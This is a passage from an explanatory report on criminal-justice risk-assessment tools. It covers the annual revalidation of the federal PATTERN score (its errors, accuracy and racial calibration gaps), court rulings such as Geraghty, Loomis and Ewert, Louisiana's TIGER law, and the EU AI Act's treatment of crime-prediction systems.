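Supervision is easier to randomize than release. Philadelphia's probation department used machine learning to identify low-risk people and randomly assigned some of them to much lighter supervision. They were charged with new crimes about as often as similar people under normal supervision. Closer supervision had apparently not been preventing many failures in this group, so their low failure rates were not just a result of it. A similar trial with high-risk people would be a better test of the scores that matter most to a parole board, but it would mean giving less supervision to the people officials worry about most.

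## What has yearly revalidation in US federal prisons shown?

Since December 2018, federal law has required the US Justice Department to check a risk score every year and publish the results. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has used this score, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), on the people in its custody since January 2020.

The First Step Act, a bipartisan prison reform law, requires the Attorney General to "review, validate, and release publicly" the risk assessment system every year, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the first report in the series. Each review must test the score's accuracy, look for unjustified differences in reoffending between groups in the same risk category, and check that the score relies on facts that can change in prison. In August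 2020, the institute hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to do this work. Unlike most of the people who tested the earlier federal parole score, they had not built the score they were testing.

### What a risk category is worth

PATTERN puts each prisoner in one of four risk categories: minimum, low, medium or high. The line between low and medium matters most because it affects how quickly prisoners can earn credit toward early release. Prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they successfully take part in approved programs, unless their offense disqualifies them. Those in the minimum and low categories earn 15 days if their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row. Over twelve months of programs, that comes to 180 days instead of 120.

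The line also affects decisions to release people early to community supervision, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the Bureau considered the score, among other factors, for home confinement. In January 2020 the Department of Justice announced that completing programs could lead to prerelease custody or a 12-month cut in a sentence.

### How PATTERN scores a prisoner

PATTERN consists of four point scores. Men and women each have one for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending, and a prisoner's overall risk category is the higher of the two categories those scores give. Any reoffending means a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release, not counting traffic offenses other than drunk driving. Violent reoffending means an arrest for a violent crime.

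The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how developers built the current version, 1.3, using data on 150,592 people released in fiscal years 2009 to 2013. (A federal fiscal year starts the previous October, and all release years below are fiscal years.) They used boosted regression, a machine-learning method that fits many models in turn and drops items that don't help, then converted the weights into whole points. In the men's score for any reoffending, age has a weight of 0.07, so each step down through six age bands adds 7 points, from 0 for men over 60 to 35 for men under 26.

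A long criminal history adds up to 40 points. A man can take off at most 20 points by completing things in prison: 12 for eleven or more programs, 4 for residential drug treatment, 2 for finishing high school and 2 for work courses. A 24-year-old whose record adds the full 40 points starts with 75. If he does all of this and never breaks a rule, he still has 55, the lowest score in the high category, and he cannot leave that category until he turns 26. Congress wanted a score based on things prisoners can change, but his depends mostly on his age and criminal record.

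### How a new version or cut-off moves a person

The Bureau began with version 1.2 and replaced it with version 1.3 in April 2022. The table shows what this could mean for one person, an invented man serving a sentence for selling drugs. It gives his points for risk of any reoffending.

| Item | His record | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 21 | 21 |
| Criminal history points, a federal tally of past sentences | Five | 16 | 16 |
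| History of violence | One minor act three years ago | 5 | 5 |
| Rule-breaking in prison | One minor report two years ago | 1 | 1 |
| Education | High school diploma | −4 | −2 |
| Drug treatment | Not needed | −9 | −6 |
| All other items | Nothing to count | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **30** | **35** |

Version 1.2 rated men with 9 to 30 points as low risk, so he was just inside the category. The cut-offs published with version 1.3 in December 2021 would have moved him to medium, which covered 33 to 44 points. But when the Attorney General adopted the new version, he also raised the top of the low category from 32 points to 39, so the man stayed in it. His score for violence was low throughout. His category, and with it a third of his possible credits, depended on which document the Bureau followed, even though nothing about him had changed.

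The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) explains that the higher cut-offs were meant to let more people earn the extra credits and to reduce racial disparities. More people did qualify. On the men's score for any reoffending, 43% of men released in 2017 were in the two lower categories under the old cut-offs, compared with 52% of men released in 2018 under the new ones, though average scores were about the same in both years. But the share of men in the lower categories who reoffended also rose, from 23% to 29%.

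### The errors disclosed in January 2021

Hester and Labrecque started by going through the data and computer code behind version 1.2, and they found mistakes at two stages.

Some of the errors were in the Bureau's scoring sheets, which had three sets of wrong points and one wrong cut-off. The women's violence score, for example, gave 20 points instead of 10 for the longest criminal record. Medium risk began at 20, so that item alone could put a woman in the medium category.

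Other errors were in the data used to build the score. The developers had counted each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed program, counted people who joined a program as having completed it, and used age at release instead of age at assessment. The Act had allowed 210 days to produce the score, and a government shutdown shortened that further, so some mistakes are not surprising. When the consultants corrected the data and reran the models, 37 of 60 weights changed.

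They then applied a provisional corrected version to the 130,669 people in federal custody on November 28, 2020. About 11%, or 14,170 people, would change category. Of these, 2,585 would move up across the line between low and medium, and 2,893 would move down across it. The consultants thought the errors had not yet deprived anyone of credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners from taking part in programs.

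The first version of the review that the institute posted said the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. A revised version reduced this to the 1,745 affected by the scoring-sheet errors, because the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. Everyone else stayed on the old weights for another fifteen months. The institute also postponed testing the score's accuracy until the score was corrected, so the first yearly revalidation report did not include that test.

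The December 2021 review disclosed a bigger problem. Staff had been scoring prisoners by hand, and for more than 20% of prisoners the category they recorded differed from the one a computer produced from the same records, about twice the share affected by the wrong weights. Staff had kept only the final category in the computer system, so the Bureau had to pull paper files to find the cause. It automated the scoring in August 2021.

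The accuracy tests could not have revealed this because they all used scores that a computer calculated afterward from old records. They measured how well PATTERN would have worked if staff had made no mistakes.

### Accuracy from 2014 to 2019

The consultants tested version 1.3 on five groups of people released later than the people used to build it. The table shows the AUC for each group, using the last score before release and a three-year follow-up. The figures for 2019 come from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

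| Released in | People | Published | Men, any reoffending | Men, violent | Women, any reoffending | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 74,375 | December 2021 | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.750 |
| 2016 | 42,353 | December 2021 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.768 | 0.749 |
| 2017 | 38,333 | December 2021 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| 2018 | 37,874 | March 2023 | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.779 | 0.767 |
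| 2019 | 40,293 | August 2024 | 0.775 | 0.770 | 0.776 | 0.745 |

These are good results for a prison score, better than the 0.73 that the Sentencing Commission found for the Salient Factor Score. PATTERN also does well on Ohlin and Duncan's test, which counts prediction errors. Among men released in 2019, 46.8% reoffended, so predicting that no one would reoffend would have produced 16,436 errors. Predicting that only those in the medium and high categories would reoffend would have produced 10,356 errors, or 37% fewer. The early parole tables reduced errors by an average of 16%, but the comparison favors PATTERN because there are the most errors to remove when about half the people fail.

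The men's score for violence fails the same test. Only 18.9% of the men had a new arrest for violence, and even in the high category the rate was 38.7%. Predicting violence for every man in the medium and high categories would produce nearly twice as many errors as predicting it for no one.

The men's score for any reoffending has been getting slightly worse at ranking men by risk. Its AUC fell from 0.789 to 0.775 in two years, more than chance would easily explain. The AUC for men's first scores in prison fell in every group, from 0.763 to 0.739. The cause could be drift, or the men released may have become more alike, which also lowers an AUC. The reviews' threshold for a strong AUC is 0.714, so this slow decline doesn't change the rating.

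Reoffending rates within the categories have also moved a little. Between the 2018 and 2019 releases, the rate of any reoffending among men fell by one to two percentage points in every category. The rate of violent reoffending among men rated high for violence rose from 35.0% for the 2014–15 releases to 38.7% for 2019. As with the Salient Factor Score, a prisoner's score sheet shows a category but no percentage. The yearly reviews do let outsiders see these changes.

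Yearly revalidation results for rare outcomes mostly reflect chance. Among women rated high risk for violence, the violent reoffending rate was 37.0% for 2018 releases and 21.4% for 2019 releases, but each rate is based on fewer than 60 women.

### Over- and under-prediction by race and sex

The consultants also tested whether people of different races with the same score reoffended at the same rate. The table shows the average difference in reoffending rate, in percentage points, between each group and white people of the same sex with the same score. A minus sign means the group reoffended less often, so PATTERN overestimated its risk compared with that of white people.

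| | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any reoffending** | | | | |
| Black men | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Asian men | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −9.3 |
| Native American men | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Black women | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic women | −5.8 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Native American women | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +11.1 |
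| **Violent reoffending** | | | | |
| Black men | +5.0 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +4.9 |

For Black men, the overestimate of any reoffending was too small to distinguish from chance at first, but it grew in each later group shown. The score for violence underestimated their risk by about five points throughout.

The problem is worse near the cut-off, where it matters most, than these averages suggest. Among women released in 2014–15 with a score of 35, then the lowest medium score, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with about 44% of Black and Hispanic women. The consultants calculated that taking about six points off Black women's scores would have made the predictions equal. So a Black woman with 41 points was about as likely to reoffend as a white woman with 35, but under the current cut-offs the Black woman is classed as medium risk and the white woman as low risk.

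The institute had missed this earlier because it relied on AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people. In January 2021 it described version 1.2 as apparently well calibrated by race, citing AUCs between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group. But a score can rank Black women well while overestimating the risk of all of them. When the consultants later compared people with equal scores in the data for version 1.2, they found much the same gaps. In the Seton Hall Law Review, Cyphert (2020) had already questioned the reliance on AUC and called for the release of PATTERN's data.

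The causes are less clear. Changes in arrest rates over time may explain some of the growing gap for Black men, but the gap for Black women already existed in the data used to build the score. For Native Americans, a likely cause is missing records. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national police system, so some people's records would have been missing arrests. Among Native American men released in 2019 who were rated minimum or low risk, 53% reoffended, compared with 26% of white men with those ratings.

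The Department of Justice acknowledged in *The Attorney General's First Step Act Section 3634 Annual Report* (2022) that the higher cut-offs of April 2022 reduced the effect of these errors without correcting them. Among Black men who did not reoffend, 50% of those released in 2017 were rated medium or high, compared with 41% of those released in 2019. Among white men the share fell from 24% to 19%, so the Black rate was still about twice as high. No score can equalize every such measure when groups reoffend at different rates, but the gaps between groups at equal scores are a separate problem that a better-built score could probably reduce.

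The consultants tried changing the points for the items that caused the largest gaps. This helped in some comparisons, but with five racial and ethnic groups, a change that helped one could hurt another. Separate scores for each group would probably work better, but they could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In 2022 the institute consulted eight outside experts, including Mayson, and a wider set of researchers and advocates. Some of them wanted the score to predict convictions instead of arrests. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect conviction data. As of August 2024, nobody knew when the data would be ready.

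### Do falling scores go with less reoffending?

The Act assumes that prisoners can lower their risk, so the reviews compare each person's first and last scores. Men released in 2019 had lowered their score for any reoffending by an average of 7.5 points. Of these men, 30.5% had dropped to a lower risk category, 66.5% had stayed in the same one and 3.0% had moved up.

| Change in category, men | Reoffended within three years |
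|---|---|
| Lower | 35.5% |
| Same | 47.4% |
| Higher | 64.8% |

The three groups are not quite comparable, because a man who starts in the minimum category cannot drop and one who starts in the high category cannot rise. The consultants therefore also compared people with the same first score. Each point gained in prison was associated with about 6% higher odds of reoffending. For example, if two men both started with 45 points, and the one who left with 45 had a 50% risk, the one who left with 35 would have a risk of about 36%. Last scores also ranked people better than first scores in all four models, so the changes contain useful information.

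Aging accounted for 32% of the average fall in men's risk scores for any reoffending and 47% of the fall for violence. For women, the shares were 17% and 7%.

The consultants wrote in December 2021 that lowering one's risk level may make reoffending less likely. The data can't show this, because a man who completes eleven programs may have been more determined to stay out of prison from the start. His lower score would then predict his success even if the programs taught him nothing. Only a comparison with similar men who wanted places in the same programs but didn't get them would show whether the programs help.

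### Did the yearly duty work?

The yearly reviews soon fell behind schedule. The first came out in January 2021, and the next three followed after gaps of 11, 15 and 17 months. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* still listed the August 2024 review as the latest test of PATTERN, and no later one seems to have appeared since. The need to wait for outcomes cannot fully explain the delay, because by October 2026 everyone released through September 2023 had been out for at least three years.

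*Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), an academic journal article, reports tests of PATTERN. Two of the three researchers are the consultants who carry out the official reviews, so the article is not an independent check.

The yearly review requirement was most useful at the beginning. Consultants found errors in PATTERN's data after the tool had gone through its developers, a committee of experts and public comment. Those errors led to a new version, which the Justice Department adopted fifteen months after the first review. The reviews also made the hand-scoring problem public, although the Bureau's researchers had found it and the Bureau had already automated the scoring by then. Without a requirement to publish, the department could have corrected these problems without disclosing them, or left them uncorrected.

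Yearly revalidation was much less effective at getting known problems fixed. The institute reported over-prediction for Black, Hispanic and Asian people in December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, and called this its leading concern, but the weights stayed the same. Even a small error that the consultants reported in March 2023 was still listed in the August 2024 review. The Bureau was giving people on the waiting list for high school equivalency classes the points meant for those enrolled, which affected 9.7% of men in the sample for the March 2023 report.

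The Act requires the department to reduce disparities as far as possible, but it sets no error threshold that would require a rebuild and no deadline for one. Version 1.3 still uses weights based on people released between 2009 and 2013, so a man scored in 2026 is compared with people released at least thirteen years earlier.

The published reviews also don't cover anyone PATTERN has affected, because everyone in them left prison before October 2019 and the Bureau did not start using the score until January 2020. The next review was to cover the first people whose release dates the score could have affected. Its results would be hard to interpret, because early releases and policing both changed during the pandemic, but it would be the first test of PATTERN in actual use.

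## How have courts and lawmakers treated the scores?

Few laws require risk scores to be tested every year, as the First Step Act does, so prisoners who distrusted a score have usually had to sue. American judges have mostly decided whether officials could legally use a score, without deciding whether it was accurate. The longest of these cases concerned the federal parole guidelines of the 1970s.

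### The federal parole guidelines in court

John Geraghty, a Chicago vice squad officer, extorted money from people who sold alcohol. In January 1974 a federal judge sentenced him for conspiracy to commit extortion and for lying to a grand jury. Two months earlier, the Board of Parole had introduced its revised guidelines, a grid that set the usual prison time by offense severity and Salient Factor Score. The judge later shortened Geraghty's sentence because under the guidelines he would not have been paroled before it ended. Officials refused him parole twice in 1976, and he sued that September. He left prison in June 1977, but the case continued until 1983 on behalf of other federal prisoners in central Pennsylvania.

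Geraghty's lawyers objected that the guidelines gave almost no weight to a prisoner's conduct in prison, ignored the length of the judge's sentence, and let parole officials decide for themselves how serious each crime was. The seven-item score then in use counted only facts from before prison, so nothing a prisoner did there could improve it.

The lawyers also tried to challenge the research behind the guidelines. In 1971, researchers working with the Board studied its decisions about young offenders and found that members' ratings of offense severity and parole prospects predicted their decisions. The Board then built its grid on those two factors, replacing members' opinions about prospects with the score. The lawyers offered 28 exhibits on this work, along with a 1979 article showing that a statistical predictor could include facts that change during imprisonment.

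In *Geraghty v. United States Parole Com'n* (1982), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania held that it was not relevant whether the Parole Board's research was valid or whether its conclusions could properly apply to real parole decisions. The judge admitted the exhibits on that research only as a guide to the Board's policies. The court had to decide only whether the guidelines fit the statute. It found that they did, because in 1976 Congress had told the new Parole Commission to write guidelines and had left the weight of each factor to its discretion.

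In *Geraghty v. United States Parole Commission* (1983), the Third Circuit affirmed the decision. The court quoted the congressional report on the 1976 law, which called predictive devices "at best an inexact science" and advised caution. The report also said that Congress had left the items out of the statute so that the Commission could keep refining them. The Commission did refine them, and its score kept its ranking accuracy in later tests, but the ruling did not depend on that and would have protected an untested score too.

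Courts gave other prisoners much the same answer. One, named Shahid, had a Salient Factor Score of 7 and an offense rated very high in severity. After 20 months in prison, he received a notice that the guidelines indicated 36 to 45 months and that his case did not warrant an exception. A trial judge in Alabama found that the Commission had abused its discretion. But in 1979 the appeals court said Congress wanted the Commission, not judges, to decide how much each fact about a prisoner mattered.

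### Can a revised guideline increase a punishment?

The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, including laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. This caused a problem for a parole system that kept revising its guidelines, because a new version could keep people in prison longer for crimes committed before the revision.

Lawrence Forman objected when the Commission applied its 1979 guidelines to him. In *United States ex rel. Forman v. McCall* (1983), the Third Circuit agreed that this was retroactive and put him at a disadvantage. According to a later Third Circuit opinion in the case, the court also held that the guidelines counted as laws if the Commission applied them "without substantial flexibility." It sent the case back for a finding on how much discretion the Commission actually used. The Supreme Court had not decided whether such guidelines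 counted as laws, and the appeals courts disagreed.

Whether the guidelines are a law affects how easily the Commission can update the score. Suppose a man is a good risk under the version in force when he commits his crime, with a usual range of 16 to 20 months. While he is in prison, the Commission revises the score, and he becomes a fair risk with a range of 20 to 24 months. If the guidelines are a law, the Commission could not use the new version against him, even if it is more accurate. It would have to keep the old version for people sentenced earlier and could be running several versions at once.

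The Commission could avoid this by departing from the guidelines often enough to show that they were flexible. But the 1976 law allowed departures only for good cause, and Congress expected the Commission to reconsider the guidelines if departures became frequent. In the Geraghty case, about 80% of initial decisions fell within the guideline range. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania noted that a lower share might well violate the statute.

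### Risk scores reach the sentencing judge

By 2010 prosecutors and probation officers were also giving judges risk scores at sentencing. Judges punish for several reasons, including what the offender deserves, and the chance of another crime is relevant to only some of those reasons.

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property in Indiana. The judge considered his results on the Level of Service Inventory, a tool many American parole boards used, and on a questionnaire that screens for addiction. Malenchik argued that the judge should not have used the results. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Malenchik v. State* (2010) summarizes the state supreme court's decision, which treated the use of such tools as a practice supported by research evidence.

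The court let judges use the scores to decide how a person serves a sentence, such as on probation or in a treatment program, but not how long the sentence is. In a second case, J.S. v. State, the court applied the same rule to a person convicted of child molesting and upheld the eight-year sentence. The Indiana Office of Court Services (2010) reports that the score could not count in the defendant's favor and that the judge had been free to disregard it.

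The court left each judge to decide how far to trust the scores. The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used* quotes the opinion as deferring to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges." A trial judge can see whether a score fits the other facts about a defendant, but no judge sees enough outcomes, sorted by score, to notice that a tool's predicted rates have become 50% too high.

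### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin's highest court considered the same question in much more detail in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the dismissed charges.

The state's report on Loomis included scores from COMPAS, which the corrections department had adopted in 2012. He scored as high risk on all three scales, which covered misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether a person went to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor still told the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history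 under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not check the formula because Northpointe treated it as a trade secret. He also had a right to an individual sentence, but the score described a group. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

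The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). On accuracy, it noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record, including that he had 12 earlier arrests and had been returned to custody at least five times while on parole. He could correct any wrong answer, even though he could not see how the formula used it.

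Letting defendants check the answers behind their scores gives them real but limited protection. Mistakes in the answers are common enough to matter, and defendants are well placed to notice them. But consultants found wrong weights and miscounted programs in the federal prisons' PATTERN score only because they had the data and computer code. A prisoner with a correct list of answers would not have found those errors.

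The court said that a score based on group data, used along with other facts, gives the judge more information about the individual, but that the score could not be the deciding factor. It reasoned that because men reoffend more often than women, a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. COMPAS's method was a trade secret, so the two sides could not agree on how it accounted for sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk. The state said that it scored everyone in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex.

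The court's limits on the use of scores are hard to apply. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone. But a judge may use one to identify low-risk people who are headed for prison and give them a different sentence, and as one factor in deciding whether a person can live safely in the community. Suppose two men commit the same crime and would both normally go to prison. If the judge gives probation to the one with the lower score, the judge has followed the rule, but the other man goes to prison partly because his score is higher.

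### The warnings

The court considered whether COMPAS had been validated. New York had tested it on people on probation and found its accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. In a 2010 California study, the scale for any new crime met the conventional standard of accuracy, but the scale for violence did not. ProPublica had published its analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County seven weeks before the ruling. Wisconsin had not completed its own validation study four years after adopting the tool.

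The justices said they were not in a position to judge the science. Instead, they required any report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings that:

- Northpointe had kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
- The scores could identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies had questioned whether COMPAS classed too many minority offenders as high risk.
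- COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin had not tested it on its own population, and risk tools needed constant monitoring and updating as populations changed.
- The developers had meant the tool for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The fourth warning is the closest an American court came to addressing drift in these cases. The court wrote that a state using such a tool must be able to maintain it and monitor its accuracy. But it neither ordered Wisconsin to run a study nor set a date after which an untested score could no longer be used, so the state could comply for years by printing the same warning on every report.

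It is also unclear how a judge should use the warnings. Suppose a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, and the judge has read that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The judge cannot tell from the warning whether the right score would be 7 or 5. In Broward County, Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate, so a judge who discounted the 8 would probably have underestimated the risk. A local table showing how often people with each score had reoffended, like the one Illinois parole boards had in the 1930s, would have been much more useful.

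The warnings did not change the outcome for Loomis. His trial judge said afterward that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the state supreme court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. That is possible, since Loomis had a long record, but a judge cannot easily know what sentence he would have given had he not seen the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required judges to say more on the record about a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance. She also criticized her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief even though they were having trouble understanding the tool. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

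It is unclear whether the warnings changed sentences for anyone else, and the court set up no way to find out. Researchers could run an experiment like the one on bail in Wisconsin, attaching the warnings to a random half of reports and comparing the sentences. The warnings might not have the effect the justices hoped for. When the US Board of Parole tested its prediction table in the 1970s, just asking members to write down a man's chances led them to order longer terms.

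### Canada's duty of accuracy

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences for a murder and an attempted murder in 1984. He objected to five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada had used on him. One was the Psychopathy Checklist, which is designed to diagnose a personality disorder but is also used to predict reoffending. The others were Static-99, two guides that estimate the risk of violence, and a rating scale for sexual offenders. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had considered results from some of them when deciding his security level, his requests for escorted leave and whether to recommend parole.

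Ewert first complained in April 2000. The prison service acknowledged questions about the tools and said it would get an independent opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint, saying a review was under way. Two courts then dismissed his case as premature because of that review. When his new lawsuit reached trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review. The eighteen years in the title of Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* run from the first complaint to the final ruling.

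Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to make sure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. At the trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but he could not say whether the bias was small and tolerable or profound. The government's expert said the tools were valid and unbiased, but the judge found her evidence of little help.

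The trial judge ruled for Ewert, but an appeals court reversed because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. To show that, he would have needed the scores and later records of many Indigenous prisoners, which the prison service was in a much better position to collect.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected that test. Ewert had to show only that the service had reason to doubt the tools and had not taken reasonable steps to check them. The service had known of the concerns since 2000. It had studied some other tools because of the same concerns and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, so research was possible.

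The government argued that the law covered only record-keeping, so the service only had to record a man's score correctly. It also argued that a risk score can predict well or badly but cannot be accurate or inaccurate. The majority replied that the law covered "any information" about an offender, and that in ordinary language a score that predicts badly is inaccurate. It added that officials valued the tools because researchers could test them, so it was reasonable to expect testing. Two of the nine judges disagreed. They thought the duty covered facts such as a man's age, criminal record and courses taken, and that Parliament had not meant to require the service to do research.

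The court said that if the prison service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to at least study whether, and how far, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. It might then have to change how it used them or stop using them.

Ewert's constitutional arguments failed, although they rested on the same facts. To win on liberty, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk. To win on equality, he had to show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. He could show neither because Hart could not say how large the bias was. The government lost on the statute because the research had not been done, but the lack of research helped it on the constitutional claims.

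The remedy was a formal declaration that the service had broken the law. It did not cancel any decision about Ewert, who would have to challenge each one separately, or restore the trial judge's temporary order against using the tools on him.

The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) tested a tool that helps set a prisoner's first security level, and found that it still had predictive validity for Indigenous men entering prison. The scale was not among the five tools in the lawsuit, so the test was not the research that the court had required. Predictive validity also usually refers to how well a scale ranks people by risk, so a scale can have it and still overestimate the risk of every Indigenous man it rates.

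### Which legal route leads to a test?

The rulings rest on different legal grounds, and only the Canadian statute produced an instruction to test a score.

| Legal route | Case | Result | Did the court require a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parole statute | Geraghty | The Commission could choose the items and weights | No |
| Ban on retroactive punishment | Forman | Guidelines count as laws if applied too rigidly | No |
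| Due process | Loomis | Judges may use COMPAS, with warnings | No |
| Rules of evidence | Loomis | They do not apply at sentencing | No |
| Equality | Ewert | The claim failed for lack of evidence | No |
| Statutory duty of accuracy | Ewert | The prison service broke its duty | Yes, if it kept using the tools |

Under the rules of evidence in many American trials, a judge must check that an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears about it, and can ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail such a check, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not consider the argument because those rules do not apply at sentencing. The state can therefore use a method at sentencing that a judge might not allow at trial.

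The rules do apply in some hearings about confining sexual offenders after their sentences, but they have not been much of an obstacle there. In 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court accepted evidence from tools including Static-99 because experts generally accepted them. General acceptance is a poor test of whether a table's rates are still right, because evaluators can all be using the same outdated table, as they did with Static-99 for almost a decade.

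American courts have hardly considered equal protection challenges to risk scores. Loomis objected to the use of his sex but brought the claim under due process. An equal protection claim might have been stronger, because in 1976 the Supreme Court struck down different drinking ages for men and women even though the state had statistics to support them. But winning such a claim could make scores less accurate, since a tool that ignored sex would tend to overestimate women's risk. Equal protection concerns have also made the US government wary of separate PATTERN scores for each racial group.

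A lawsuit can also help without a final ruling, because the parties can demand evidence from each other. In 2018, people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as minors sued New York's parole board, which uses COMPAS, in Flores v. Stanford. In 2021 the federal court ordered Northpointe to give the prisoners' expert data behind the tool, under confidentiality rules. The Loomis case produced no such order. An order like this lets an outsider check the weights, but it helps only people who have lawyers, an expert and several years to wait.

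A duty of accuracy works better than due process mainly because of what the prisoner has to prove. A due process claim requires him to show that a score made his own treatment unfair. Under the Canadian statute, he must show that the agency had reason to doubt the score and did not take reasonable steps to check it. He does not have to prove the score wrong, which would take scores and outcomes that only the agency routinely holds. Even so, Ewert's case took eighteen years, and the court gave the agency no deadline for the research.

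### Laws that require a score

Many American legislatures were telling judges to use scores while judges were still debating whether they could. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed some of the laws in force in 2016. Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, and Oklahoma used one to decide who was eligible for punishment in the community. Ohio told its corrections department to choose a single validated tool for several purposes, including sentencing. A tool that had passed one test in another state twenty years earlier could count as "validated".

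Idaho had a more useful rule, because it showed judges how often people in each risk category reoffended and required someone to keep the figures up to date. If a court there ordered a report before sentencing, the report for certain offenders had to include current recidivism rates for people at low, moderate and high risk. This is close to what Ohlin did for the Illinois parole board.

Louisiana has gone furthest in making a score decisive. In 2016 its law let some judges use a validated tool before sentencing. In 2024 the state abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime from August of that year onward. It also barred people already in the system from parole hearings unless its risk tool, TIGER, rates them low risk.

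A TIGER score can by itself bar a prisoner from a parole hearing, whereas in Wisconsin a score may not be the deciding factor. Under the old federal guidelines, examiners could replace the score with their own judgment if they gave reasons. TIGER relies on facts from before prison, such as criminal record, age at first arrest and work history, so a prisoner cannot earn a hearing by completing programs. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a nearly blind 70-year-old man had lost his chance of parole because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

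In Burgess's table, 287 men at Joliet had scores from 7 to 9, and 161 of them completed parole. If Illinois had called that band moderate risk and passed a law like Louisiana's, the board could not have heard any of their cases. Louisiana's law also makes TIGER harder to check. Most people with moderate or high scores will still leave prison when their terms end, but they will be older and not on parole, so their outcomes will not show how they would have done if a board had released them earlier.

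### The European Union's AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using a computer to evaluate a person from personal data. The ban doesn't cover systems that help people assess whether someone was involved in a crime when that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime.

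The word "solely" limits the ban. A score built only from a person's address, nationality and personality test would probably be illegal, but a prison score that counts past convictions, and that staff combine with their own assessment, probably would not be. The Act classes tools that assess the risk of reoffending without relying only on profiling as high-risk, and this class would most likely include a tool like Catalonia's RisCanvi.

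Developers of high-risk systems have duties that none of the American rulings imposed. They must use suitable data, test the system, state its accuracy and monitor it once it is in use, and people must be able to oversee and overrule it. Together these duties come fairly close to a legal requirement to watch for drift. They were due to apply to crime prediction from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as machinery, they apply from August 2, 2028.

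The Act may also not cover some of the scores with the longest record, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. An agency that trained a model on past releases would probably have to meet the new duties, but one that used a points list drawn up by a committee might not.

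## How should a machine-learning score be monitored over many years?

A law can require an agency to test its score, as the First Step Act does, without saying how large an error is too large or what must happen next. The long record of parole prediction suggests some answers, and recent research on machine learning, much of it from hospitals, shows how well those answers apply to newer models.

### A plan based on the parole record

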